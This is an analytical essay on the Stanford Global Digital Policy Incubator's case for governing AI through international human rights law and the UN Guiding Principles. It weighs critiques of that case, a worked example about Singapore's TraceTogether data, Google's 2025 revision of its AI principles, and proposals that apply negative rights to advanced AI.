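# The Stanford Global Digital Policy Incubator's case for governing AI through human rights law

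## GDPi and the rules it compares

The leaders of the Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPi), a program at Stanford University, argue that governments and companies should govern artificial intelligence (AI) through the international human rights law that states have already accepted, together with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They think the ethics principles that technology companies and research groups write for themselves address only part of the problem and have no authority over anyone who did not help draft them.

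The main statement of this position is *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2019), a *Journal of Democracy* article by Eileen Donahoe, then GDPi's executive director, and Megan MacDuffee Metzger, then its associate director for research. They accept that AI requires new ways of governing, but hold that its challenges "do not require new normative principles." Their argument compares several kinds of rules that differ widely in legal force, so most of this section defines them.

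### The program at Stanford

GDPi belongs to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). Its mission statement describes a "collaboration hub" where technologists, governments, companies, diplomats, academics and civil society groups work out norms, guidelines and laws for digital technology. CDDRL announced the program in *Hub for global digital policy launches at Stanford*, which referred to "new articulations" of existing human rights law and humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The program's four areas of work were AI, digital rights, digital security and cross-border internet governance. GDPi's founders had therefore committed it to human rights law before its staff published any comparison of that law with AI ethics codes.

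The Global Digital Policy Incubator dates its launch to October 6, 2017, the day of a public event at Stanford. It succeeded the Program on Liberation Technology, which political scientist Larry Diamond started at CDDRL in 2009. For a time GDPi was part of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, founded in 2019, and Stanford Law School listed it among that center's six programs. GDPi is now at CDDRL, according to its current mission page.

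Before co-founding GDPi, Donahoe was the first US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, from 2010 to 2013, and then director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organization. While she was in Geneva, the Council made two decisions that her later argument relies on. It endorsed the Guiding Principles in June 2011, and in July 2012 it affirmed that the rights people have offline also need protection online. According to CDDRL's *Eileen Donahoe* page, she later held a State Department post under President Biden and is now an affiliated scholar at GDPi.

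Diamond leads the program as principal investigator. The Global Digital Policy Incubator's *GDPI People* page notes that he was also, for 32 years, founding co-editor of the *Journal of Democracy*, which published the 2019 article. Charles Mok, the current team's research scholar, is a former Hong Kong legislator who writes mainly on digital policy in Asia.

A passage in Donahoe's introduction to the launch event report (Global Digital Policy Incubator, 2017) fits awkwardly with the later argument. She called democratic values and human rights sacrosanct but said that past statements of them, including the US Bill of Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, "no longer meet the needs of our radically changed digitized ecosystem." Eighteen months later she and Metzger presented the Universal Declaration as a foundation that already exists and only needs applying. The two positions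 are compatible if "rearticulating" the old texts means interpreting them for new cases. Even so, Donahoe conceded in 2017 that the texts do not settle digital questions by themselves, and she and Metzger wrote in 2019 that working out how they apply to AI "will take more work."

### Declarations, treaties and codes

Four questions separate the rules in GDPi's comparison: who wrote the rule, whom it binds, what it requires, and what happens on a breach.

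| Rule | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | What it requires | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) | The UN General Assembly | Nobody by its own force, though some of its rules bind states as custom | Respect for a broad list of rights | Criticism from other states |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | UN member states | States that have ratified it | Respect the listed rights and ensure them to everyone under the state's jurisdiction | The state owes the victim an effective remedy |
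| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) | UN member states | States that have ratified it | Take steps toward the listed rights, as far as resources allow | UN bodies review the state's reports and make recommendations |
| UN Guiding Principles (2011) | A UN special representative, with the Human Rights Council's endorsement | Nobody by their own force, though they address all states and companies | States protect, companies respect, and victims get a remedy | No penalty under the Principles; national law decides liability |
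| AI ethics principles | A company or group | Only those who adopt them | Whatever values the text lists | Whatever the adopter decides, plus pressure from staff or the public |

Lawyers often call treaties "hard law" and declarations "soft law." According to the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, a treaty creates legal obligations for the states that accept it, while a declaration has only persuasive force. The Universal Declaration was a statement of aspirations when the General Assembly adopted it, and UN members took almost two more decades to agree on the two Covenants, the treaties that turned its contents into obligations. Some of the Declaration's provisions, such as the bans on torture and racial discrimination, have since become customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The Declaration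 and the Covenants make up the International Bill of Human Rights.

A state that joins a human rights treaty takes on three duties, which the United Nations describes as respecting, protecting and fulfilling rights. The duty to respect a right means the state must not interfere with it. A government that used facial recognition to track peaceful protesters would have to justify itself under this duty. The state must also protect people from abuse by others, including companies, and fulfil rights by taking positive steps that let people enjoy them. The duty to protect matters a great deal for AI because private firms build many AI systems, and the treaties apply to those firms mainly through the laws that states pass.

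The civil and political Covenant demands more of states than the economic and social one. Its United Nations text commits each state to respect and ensure the rights of everyone within its territory and jurisdiction. The same article, reproduced on the Carter Center's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* page, requires the state to have a competent authority decide claims for a remedy and to enforce any remedies granted. Under the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), each state promises to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" to realize the rights fully over time, although it must guarantee from the outset that people can exercise them without discrimination. On these texts, a defendant whom a court treated unfairly because of a faulty risk score has a firmer claim than a worker who loses a job to automation.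 The provisions relevant to the worker concern training programs and policies for full employment.

Every UN member state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and 80 percent have ratified four or more. This supports GDPi's point that the framework has broad formal acceptance, but it is much weaker evidence of how states behave. Donahoe and Metzger themselves write that states interpret and implement the framework "in vastly different ways." Enforcement depends first on national courts and legislation, then on regional and international complaint procedures when those fail.

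### The UN Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles are the part of GDPi's proposal that applies to companies. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011, wrote them. In *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, Ruggie (2011) described an earlier attempt that failed. A group of UN experts had drafted "Norms" that would have given companies, directly under international law, the same range of duties that states accept by treaty. Business and human rights groups split bitterly over the draft, few governments supported it, and the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to act. Ruggie then spent six years on research and held 47 international consultations before presenting a text that left existing law unchanged. The Human Rights Council endorsed it on June 16, 2011, according to the published edition, the United Nations'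 *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011).

The text has three parts, or pillars. The first is the state's duty to protect people from abuse by third parties, including companies. This is a duty of conduct, so a state is not automatically responsible for what a private firm does, but it can breach its obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. The second pillar is the corporate responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with harm that occurs. Donahoe and Metzger blur this division a little when they write that firms have responsibilities to "respect and protect" rights, since Ruggie assigns protection to the state.

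The second pillar works mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four steps:

1. **Assess.** The company identifies its actual and possible effects on particular people, drawing on human rights expertise and consulting those who may be affected. This study is the human rights impact assessment. It should take all internationally recognized rights as its reference point, and the company should repeat it before major decisions such as a product launch.
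2. **Act.** Managers assign responsibility for the findings to the right departments, with the budget and authority to prevent or reduce the harm.
3. **Track.** The company checks whether its response worked, using indicators and feedback from the people concerned.
4. **Communicate.** It tells outsiders how it is dealing with the effects, through formal reports where the risks are severe.

Due diligence in Ruggie's sense requires a company to consider what could hurt other people, as well as the risks to itself that ordinary risk management covers. If it cannot deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms, or those that delay would make impossible to repair.

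A company's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in the harm. Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and the software marks down people from one ethnic group. The employer causes harm when it rejects applicants on that basis, and it should stop doing so. A developer that trained the software on biased records may have contributed to the harm. If so, it should end its contribution and use any influence it has over the employer to reduce the remaining harm. Both should help provide a remedy. A cloud company that rents out the servers might have only a direct link to the harm through its customer. The Principles expect it to use its influence, and perhaps to end the relationship if it has none, but they do not require it to provide the remedy itself.

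Remedy, the third pillar, covers redress such as an apology, compensation, a fine or a court order to stop the conduct. States should provide it through courts and other bodies such as labor tribunals and ombudsperson offices. Companies should run or join complaint procedures that people can use before a dispute grows. Ruggie's conditions for these procedures include accessibility, transparency and a known timetable. A company cannot legitimately be the sole judge of a complaint against itself, so the procedure should aim at an agreed solution or send the case to an independent third party.

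The Guiding Principles are soft law, an international standard that carries authority without being legally binding, and they create no new obligations in international law. "Binding law against voluntary codes" is therefore an imprecise summary of GDPi's position, because the treaties bind states. A company does not break international law merely by ignoring the Guiding Principles, just as it would not by ignoring its own ethics principles, although it may break national laws on discrimination or privacy.

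A company chooses whether to have ethics principles and what goes into them, whereas the Guiding Principles address every company, of any size and in any country, and cover all internationally recognized rights. They also set out a procedure that outsiders can check and a parallel duty on states to legislate where company conduct falls short. How much practical authority this gives them over a reluctant company is disputed.

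### The ethics principles of the late 2010s

AI ethics principles are statements of values for developing and using AI that a company or group adopts voluntarily. Many existed by the time Donahoe and Metzger wrote. Google and Microsoft had each published their own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, had issued the Asilomar Principles in 2017. Large technology firms had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work with other organizations on responsible practice. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, had an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, and a consortium of researchers was promoting fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.

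Public controversy surrounded these efforts. Employees at Google and Microsoft protested plans to sell certain AI products to governments. In June 2018 the press reported that Google would not renew a Pentagon contract its staff opposed, and in July Microsoft urged Congress to regulate facial recognition. Google acted under pressure from its staff, without a law to compel it, which suggests that voluntary commitments and the people who care about them can have some effect. Microsoft, by contrast, asked for legislation, which could set a rule for its competitors in a way its own principles could not.

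Donahoe and Metzger call the ethics initiatives valuable and credit firms with clarifying their commitments. But they object that no initiative covers the whole range of risks or has global support, and that each lacks "normative sway" over those who did not help draft it. Ruggie had described business and human rights in much the same terms before 2008, as a field of separate initiatives with no authoritative focal point. The number of AI initiatives has since grown. The UN working group on business and human rights counted more than 50 based on ethics, responsibility or safety principles in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), though it also saw a recent shift from voluntary guidelines toward binding rules.

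The complaint about reach is correct almost by definition, since a code that a company adopts for itself cannot commit anyone else. Treaties have a similar limit, because they bind only the states that ratify them. But they have legal status and much wider acceptance than any ethics code, with nearly two hundred governments having accepted at least some of the core treaties. The article gives too little evidence for the complaint about coverage. Donahoe and Metzger name the ethics codes but don't examine what any of them contains. Instead, they argue for human rights law by matching articles of the Universal Declaration to the harms that people fear from AI.

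## Whether existing rights cover the harms of AI

Donahoe and Metzger's April 2019 article rests on four premises: human rights law puts the human person at the center of any assessment of AI; it covers the main concerns about the technology, from privacy to the chance to contest a decision; it assigns duties to both governments and companies; and it has a global legitimacy that no new ethics code can match. The first two premises are about what the rights contain, so one can judge them before asking whom the rights bind.

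Putting the person at the center means judging an AI system by what it does to people, more than by its technical properties. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, give evidence that researchers may overlook these effects. They cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language-processing models, which found little discussion of why the bias was harmful or to whom. They also answer the complaint that a focus on humans neglects animals and other beings, arguing that human rights can matter without being the only thing that matters.

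The premise of putting people first does little to set human rights law apart, because many ethics codes profess to do the same. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021), a review GDPi produced with the organization Global Partners Digital, points out that "human-centric AI" could mean that people's rights come before everything else, or only that a human stays involved in the process. A list of rights makes the idea more definite, provided the list covers the harms in question. The case for human rights law therefore depends mostly on the premise that existing rights cover the harms of AI.

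### Matching rights to harms

Donahoe and Metzger support that premise by pairing articles of the Universal Declaration with public concerns about AI.

| Articles | Rights | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal protection and non-discrimination | Biased data and unfair machine decisions |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Autonomous weapons beyond human control, and an arms race to build them |
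| 8 to 11 | Effective remedy and due process | Opaque decisions for which nobody answers |
| 12 | Privacy | Loss of privacy and exposure of personal data |
| 19 | Freedom of expression, including access to information | Algorithms that moderate content and choose what users see |
| 20 and 21 | Association, peaceful assembly and political participation | Effects on civic groups, elections and human agency |
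| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Job loss through automation |

Existing rights apply most clearly where AI gives an institution a new way to cause a harm those rights already cover. Several US jurisdictions had begun using AI in sentencing and parole, and Donahoe and Metzger worried that the officials formally responsible did not understand what the software based its results on. A defendant who cannot learn what produced a risk score has no real way to contest it, and the right to a fair hearing exists to give people the chance to do so.

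Other rights identify what is at stake but leave the decision open. The right to life does not settle whether an army may use a weapon that selects its own targets, since soldiers may lawfully kill in war. Much of the answer has to come from humanitarian law, and Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (2025) calls for military AI to comply with it. Articles 23 and 25 promise protection against unemployment and support for people who lose their livelihood, but a government could honor them either by retraining displaced workers or by slowing automation.

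Donahoe and Metzger claim more for some rights than for others. They write that the right to privacy "addresses" the concern about personal data, while the right to life "can form the foundation" for dealing with autonomous weapons and the right to work "can guide" decisions about displaced workers. They show that nearly every major public worry about AI in 2019 falls under some right. This is useful, but weaker than showing that the rights determine what to do.

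One harm the Incubator describes, that automation may "exacerbate inequality," has no matching right in the Universal Declaration. Articles 23 and 25 guarantee each person a minimum but don't limit the gap between rich and poor. The Incubator's list of rights also omits Article 27, on cultural life and the interests of authors, which has become more important now that developers train models on books and art. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) calls cultural rights "a neglected category of human rights."

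### A worked example: contact tracing and the police

How far a right can settle a question depends on the tests that courts and UN bodies have developed for applying it, and privacy has some of the most developed tests. Donahoe applied them to digital contact tracing in Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren't Yet Serious About AI's Risk to Human Rights* (2020). According to the article, many people would support tracing used only to slow the coronavirus but would object if the data also went to law enforcement or immigration agencies. "The key principles here are necessity, proportionality, and legality," Donahoe said.

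Those principles come from practice under Article 17 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. The article has no clause setting out when a state may limit the right. According to the UN human rights office's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), guidance comes instead from sources such as the Human Rights Committee's decisions and the Siracusa Principles, an expert statement on limiting rights. These sources give four tests: legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

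Singapore soon faced the situation Donahoe had described. Its TraceTogether app and token used Bluetooth to log which other users a person had been near, and deleted the records after 25 days. This was hardly AI, but the same problem arises with any system that gathers personal data for one purpose when the data could be used for another. The privacy statement had promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021). In January 2021, with 78 percent of residents taking part, the government told parliament that police could demand the data under a general power to obtain evidence for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan (2021), admitted that he had not thought of this power when he gave earlier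 assurances. Singapore had not ratified the Covenant, so failing the tests would not have breached that treaty, but the tests can still be used to identify what was wrong with the policy and what was not.

Legality requires a law that specifies in some detail when officials may interfere with privacy. Police access in January 2021 looks weak on this test. A law authorised it, but that law covered every kind of data and every criminal investigation, and users had read a promise that suggested the police would not have such access. A statute in force from March 1 did much better. As Singapore explained in its reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur (2021), the statute restricted police requests to listed serious offences, including terrorism, murder and rape, and only parliament could extend the list.

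A legitimate aim is a separate requirement from legality, although Stanford HAI's article combines the two. Slowing an epidemic and solving a murder both qualify, but finding out who attended an opposition meeting would not.

A measure is necessary only if it is needed for its aim and nothing less intrusive would do. For the health use, Singapore reported that the average time to trace contacts fell from four days to less than two. For the police use, investigators would have to show in each case why phone records or witnesses were not enough. Balakrishnan argued only that serious crimes may make the data necessary.

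Judging proportionality means weighing the gain against the intrusion. A contact log exposes everyone who spent time near a suspect, and most of them are innocent. Many Singaporeans also had little choice about using the system, because some malls and cinemas required it. The intrusion might still be justified in a kidnapping case, but hardly in a shoplifting case. Police access could also damage the health program if people responded by leaving their tokens at home.

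The health use passes these tests, unrestricted police access probably fails them, and access limited to grave crimes is arguable. The UN special rapporteur on privacy called the case "surveillance creep," while Singapore replied that its new statute had narrowed an existing power. Both had a point, since the data was used beyond the purpose users had been promised, and the statute did reduce police access.

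An instruction to "be fair" would leave nearly all of this undecided. A murder victim's family could say that using the log is fair, while a user could object that breaking the promise is unfair. The instruction also doesn't require a published law, or require the police to show that they had no milder option. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes another scholar's complaint that such commitments are "not specific enough to be action-guiding."

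The comparison is somewhat too favorable to human rights law, though. A code with the rule "use health data only for health" would have immediately settled whether police could use the data, and TraceTogether's privacy statement was such a rule. The government could drop it, so its defect was a lack of authority more than vagueness.

### Abstraction, individualism and inequality

In *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*, legal scholar Nathalie Smuha discusses the criticisms that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. The first concerns the framework's legitimacy, and the other three concern its coverage.

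Smuha sees abstraction as partly an advantage. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), she argues that broad principles can apply to situations nobody foresaw, and that repeated application gradually turns them into concrete rules. But judges interpret principles case by case, so enforcement can be uneven. She also accepts that human rights provide a direction for AI governance but not its actual components.

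Anna Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, makes a stronger claim for the law's precision. Computer scientists have at least 21 definitions of fairness, and Su thinks decades of argument among courts and advocates have narrowed what terms like "fairness" and "equality" can mean. It is less clear how much this helps an engineer. One definition of fairness requires a risk score to make errors at the same rate for every group, and another requires a given score to mean the same risk whatever a person's group. An imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both when the groups' underlying rates differ. The right to non-discrimination alone does not settle which definition to use, and Su concedes that the law's level of detail may not satisfy critics. The reply to the objection that human rights law is too abstract is therefore good for privacy,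 where the tests already exist, but most of the detail still has to be worked out for algorithmic fairness.

Smuha answers the objection about individualism by arguing that protecting individuals benefits society too, since healthy and educated people are better able to care about the common good. Most rights also allow limits for the sake of others. Su is less satisfied, and points to a British court ruling on police use of facial recognition. The right to private life protected people against the state there, but Su thinks the case failed to address the wider surveillance economy that makes the technology so common. Su also cites studies finding that lawsuits over social rights in poorer countries have tended to benefit the middle and upper classes.

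In 2021, Canadian privacy regulators found that Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, had carried out mass surveillance of Canadians. Su takes this as a sign that rights can reach beyond individual complaints, but the regulators were applying privacy statutes, so their finding is only indirect evidence about human rights law. Su also notes that the European Court of Human Rights has required states to change their institutions in cases about torture and the right to life. Su concludes that human rights law has a place in AI governance but deserves "tempered expectations."

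The claim that existing rights cover the harms of AI is weakest on inequality. Su cites the historian Samuel Moyn, who calls human rights a "powerless companion" to the widening gap between rich and poor. Smuha's point about social benefits does not answer this objection, because a country could give every citizen a decent minimum, violate nobody's privacy and still let a few owners of AI companies take most of the gains. Prabhakaran and colleagues, who favor a human rights approach, grant that concerns about distributive justice and collective goods are partly well founded. They call respect for human rights "necessary but not sufficient" for ethical AI.

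The objection about narrow scope is partly about whether rights apply between private parties and partly about which subjects they cover. Bradley and colleagues cite a Harvard study that found eight common themes in AI principles. Of these, privacy and non-discrimination overlap heavily with human rights, but human control of technology and professional responsibility are less obviously linked to those rights.

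### Rights as a floor

GDPi argues that human rights should be "the floor on which any other governance approach builds." Bradley and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a purely rights-based framework may miss some effects of AI. They reply that governments are free to go further than human rights law, and that ethical insights specific to AI can inform the analysis of rights. CircleID's *What would a human rights based approach to AI governance look like* (2023) similarly argues that ethics is useful as a complement to human rights but harmful as a substitute.

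This position is better than the 2019 article's, and more modest. Donahoe and Metzger had faulted ethics initiatives because none grasped "the full spectrum of risks." If human rights are only a floor, they do not cover the full spectrum either, and their remaining advantage is mostly their authority. They still have practical force, since a company could not use its own fairness principle to excuse a discriminatory hiring system, and a government could not set aside due process because an ethics board approved.

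### Advanced AI

Donahoe and Metzger set aside the gravest fears about AI, that machines will control society or turn on their creators. These fears concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human reasoning and which they wrote "may never exist." In 2022, Su still placed AGI in the far future.

By late 2026 that is no longer a good reason to leave it out, because researchers now discuss the control of advanced AI as a practical problem. In September 2026 Stanford HAI published a discussion in which three Stanford experts examined recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI) and whether a kill switch can make advanced systems safer. A framework meant to cover the main concerns about AI has to address these too.

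The right to life clearly covers killings by a machine, but it is harder to apply to the risk of death. Courts mostly deal with harm to identifiable people after it has happened, whereas the developer of a dangerous system might expose everyone to a small chance of death without ever injuring anyone.

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, try to extend the framework to such systems, building partly on Donahoe and Metzger. They use only negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. They leave out positive rights, such as a right to health care, because it makes no sense to require every AI system to provide it. The rights would constrain whatever goal the system has.

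To make the constraints precise, the proposal defines conduct as compatible with human rights if a designated court or similar body would judge it so. An AI system would learn from past cases to predict those judgments. Before acting, it would estimate whether a plan would interfere with a protected right and whether the law would justify the interference, much as in the contact-tracing example. It would discard plans that the court or body would probably judge incompatible.

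No plan is free of risk, so Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest treating a violation as a very large but finite penalty. Suppose a plan is worth 10 units to the system's owner and the penalty is 2,000. The system should drop the plan if the chance of a violation is above 0.5 percent, because 10 divided by 2,000 is 0.005. The size of the penalty determines how much risk the system will accept. They suggest setting it at a loss the owner would consider large, such as a significant proportion of profits. That might deter harm to one person, but it is far too small for an accident that could kill thousands. A finite penalty is also hard to reconcile with their statement that AI systems should never be allowed to violate human rights in pursuit of their goals.

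They also acknowledge that they offer no concrete technical solution, set military systems aside and assume that future AI will be good at predicting the effects of its actions. They expect that states may need to add rights, perhaps including a right not to be lied to by AI systems. This departs from Donahoe and Metzger's view that AI requires no new normative principles.

Restricting the list to negative rights makes international agreement easier, but Gabriel had already noted that such rights "have limited scope." The restriction removes most of what Articles 23 and 25 offer people who lose their jobs. It could also fail to cover a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines if no single step violated anyone's rights. Yet Donahoe and Metzger themselves had described the threat to human agency as more "foundational" than bias or job loss.

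## Who is bound, and by what authority

A right does little for the person harmed unless somebody has a duty to act on it. Donahoe and Metzger's third premise is that the human rights framework assigns duties to both governments and companies, and they claim that no other proposal for AI does so as comprehensively. The claim is plainly right about governments, because treaties bind states and a company's ethics code can't. It is harder to judge for companies, because human rights treaties apply to them only through government action.

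### From treaty to company

The law takes four steps to reach a company:

1. A state ratifies a treaty, such as one of the two Covenants.
2. The treaty obliges the state to protect people from harm by others, including private firms.
3. The state passes a statute that tells firms what to do and provides for enforcement.
4. The company has to obey the statute, whatever it thinks of the treaty.

Lawyers call this the indirect horizontal effect of human rights, as Lane (2022) explains in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*. In a 2020 comment on the right to science, which discussed AI, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights told states to impose a duty of human rights due diligence on non-state actors.

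Germany has a statute of this kind, the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act. It required Google's German subsidiary to publish a policy statement on its human rights strategy and analyze its risks. The analysis covered the subsidiary's workplaces and its suppliers, such as caterers, janitors and security firms. The subsidiary reported no relevant risk in its own operations, but said that small and medium-sized construction suppliers had less mature compliance programs. Google says it also does due diligence on its products, but describes this as part of its own human rights program.

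The German case shows that the indirect route works but can leave much uncovered. A government may ratify a treaty and never legislate, or it may legislate about suppliers and leave a chatbot's effects on its users to other laws. International case law adds little. Lane finds that when international bodies examine whether a state protected people from a private actor, they very rarely specify what standard the private actor should have met.

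### A standard the company did not write

The Guiding Principles matter most where no statute exists, because they still give a company an outside standard for due diligence and remedy. Donahoe and Metzger think the principles suit AI especially well because private products now affect so many areas of life, "often in opaque ways." The two cite Microsoft's impact assessments of its AI products as a model.

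In *Our ongoing commitment to human rights* (2022), Alexandria Walden, then Google's global head of human rights, wrote that due diligence informed the company's decisions about expanding cloud infrastructure into new countries and deploying cloud AI in various industries. Google also underwent a periodic independent assessment as a member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies and outside groups. In 2022 GNI found that Google was making good-faith efforts to implement GNI's principles on free expression and privacy. The assessment did not cover Google's compliance with the Guiding Principles as a whole.

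Donahoe and Metzger fault ethics codes for their lack of authority, but the Guiding Principles they offer instead don't legally bind companies either. Gray responds to their article and to Smuha's in *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI*. She warns that frameworks based on human rights may have some of the same problems as the ethics codes they are supposed to replace.

The best reply is that a company can rewrite its own principles at any time, but not the Guiding Principles. Once it rewrites its own, critics can only hold it to the new version. If it falls short of the Guiding Principles or withdraws its commitment to them, the standard doesn't change, and outsiders can still apply it to every company in the industry. A legislature can also make the steps they call for compulsory. The European Commission proposed a directive on corporate due diligence in 2022, and Lane saw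 elements of such duties in the draft EU AI Act.

The Guiding Principles are a better voluntary standard than a company's own code, but they are still voluntary. Donahoe and Metzger nearly concede this. They write that technology companies "would be wise" to emphasize the principles, and that there "must be clear consequences" for failures to comply. Governments would have to create those consequences.

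Gray also worries that, even if the assessments were compulsory, experts trying to predict a system's effects might concentrate on short-term harms they can measure and miss harms that build up slowly or fall on whole groups. She cites research on Facebook's human rights impact assessment in Myanmar, after the genocide against the Rohingya, as evidence that such studies need several conditions to be legitimate and effective. Experts who work close to a company's decisions may also be weaker critics than outside experts. Consulting the people affected is supposed to guard against both problems, but the company usually decides whom to consult.

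### Google's pledge and its revision

Google revised its AI principles while professing a commitment to the Guiding Principles, which makes them a useful test. The 2018 version listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions, but said it was willing to adapt its approach.

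Google's ethics code, one of those that Donahoe and Metzger criticized, already included a pledge that referred to human rights law ten months before their article appeared. The pledge covered only a technology's purpose, so a face-matching service built to find missing children would arguably have passed, even if police later used it to identify protesters. In *Respecting rights*, Google described the pledge more broadly, as a refusal to design or deploy AI that violates international law and human rights.

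On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles and dropped all four pledges. Human rights now appear once in Google's *AI Principles*, in a sentence about "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms." These are supposed to keep Google's AI in line with what users want, with social responsibility, and with generally accepted human rights and international law. ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, recorded the same wording on September 24, 2026.

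Google announced and explained the change in *Responsible AI*. It said that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks for it. It also cited a global competition for AI leadership, which it thought democracies should win. Google said its work would stay consistent with international law and human rights, and that it would weigh benefits against risks case by case.

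The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called Google's new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025). That is a little too harsh, because due diligence is the method the Guiding Principles prescribe, and if done seriously it could catch harms that a ban on certain purposes would miss. But the change made Google harder to hold to account. Under the old text, an employee could point to a weapons project and say the company had promised not to do it. Now Google decides what diligence is "appropriate," and it has no stated rule for cases where a user's goals conflict with someone else's rights.

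A commitment to the Guiding Principles may be harder to withdraw. Google had made one before 2025, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Alphabet July 2025* (2025) found it still committed to upholding them five months after the revision. Google's German subsidiary repeated the commitment in its policy statement, which describes a risk analysis from late 2025.

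GDPi's argument would predict that Google's commitment to the UN Guiding Principles would outlast its pledge about weapons. The commitment was probably harder to withdraw, because renouncing a UN standard would be more conspicuous than editing a web page, and German law required a statement on human rights in any case. But the commitment may also have survived because it restricted Google little. The Guiding Principles prescribe a process and do not rule out any particular product, so Google could drop the pledge without formally contradicting them.

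A company that accepts the Guiding Principles has already agreed that it should account to outsiders for how it handles severe risks, which gives critics a basis for demanding explanations. The NYU center asked Google to justify the change and to detail which safeguards would replace the old promises.

### What the duties require of an AI company

Even a company willing to follow the Guiding Principles may not know what they require. Lane examined 99 sets of rules, strategies and guidelines relevant to AI, all available in English and adopted before June 2022. She concluded that many help clarify human rights law, but that further clarification is badly needed, especially on the responsibilities of private AI developers and rights other than privacy and data protection.

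Part of the trouble is that the sources are general. When Lane wrote, no human rights treaty mentioned AI and no international court had decided a case about it. National and regional courts had decided a few, mostly about privacy. One, decided in The Hague in 2020, concerned a Dutch law that let officials use AI to profile people for risk in the welfare system. Ruggie wrote the Guiding Principles for business in general, and they don't address AI developers specifically.

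Due diligence is also harder to apply to AI, because it assumes that a company can foresee the effects of its actions. A machine-learning system may behave in ways its programmers did not expect, and customers may use it in ways the programmers never intended. Suppose one firm trains a general model, a second adapts it to screen tenants, and a landlord buys the result. The landlord may know nothing about the training data, and the first firm may not know that the landlord exists, so neither can easily foresee that the software will reject applicants from one ethnic group.

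Donahoe and Metzger say the framework "addresses" the question of how responsibility is divided between governments and technology companies. It provides a useful outline, but Lane's findings suggest that in 2022 it still did not specify what a particular developer should do or whom a victim could sue. She still favors a human rights approach because the law offers agreed standards, ways of balancing rights against each other, and an emphasis on remedy. Smuha similarly thinks a framework based on human rights could fall short of its purpose unless states clarify how the rights apply to AI, turn them into specific legal rules where appropriate, and strengthen enforcement.

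### Global legitimacy

Donahoe and Metzger's fourth premise is that human rights law has worldwide legitimacy. They point out that states have written its norms into constitutions and national regulations, and that governments that violate rights often still describe their conduct in the language of rights. They also had a pragmatic reason for relying on the existing framework. Given the political trends of 2019, they thought a newly negotiated framework for AI was unlikely to contain all the same commitments to human dignity, because authoritarian governments would have a chance to bargain them away.

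The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab argues instead that "a unified and binding international framework is urgently needed." It supports a proposed Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights, to which more than 50 experts contributed. The disagreement is limited, because Donahoe and Metzger oppose reopening the question of which principles should govern AI but also call for new mechanisms to hold governments and companies to existing principles. A treaty that took existing rights as given and added enforcement would fit their argument, though negotiators might still weaken those rights.

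The premise has held up fairly well at the UN. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* reports that the General Assembly adopted two resolutions by consensus recognizing that AI affects human rights, and that a UN advisory body affirmed that human rights law applies to AI. The framework has had less influence where people make decisions about AI. When the EU's AI Act was a draft, the policy institute Chatham House observed that job ads for corporate AI ethics specialists usually didn't mention human rights. Governments working on AI ethics sometimes brought in human rights lawyers late or not at all.

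Some critics dispute that human rights are universal. *Global governance of AI, cultural values and human rights*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of AI, discusses the long-standing complaint that universal rights fail to accommodate local culture and values. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Smuha's paper reports a harsher version, that human rights continue an imperial habit of imposing one set of values on everyone.

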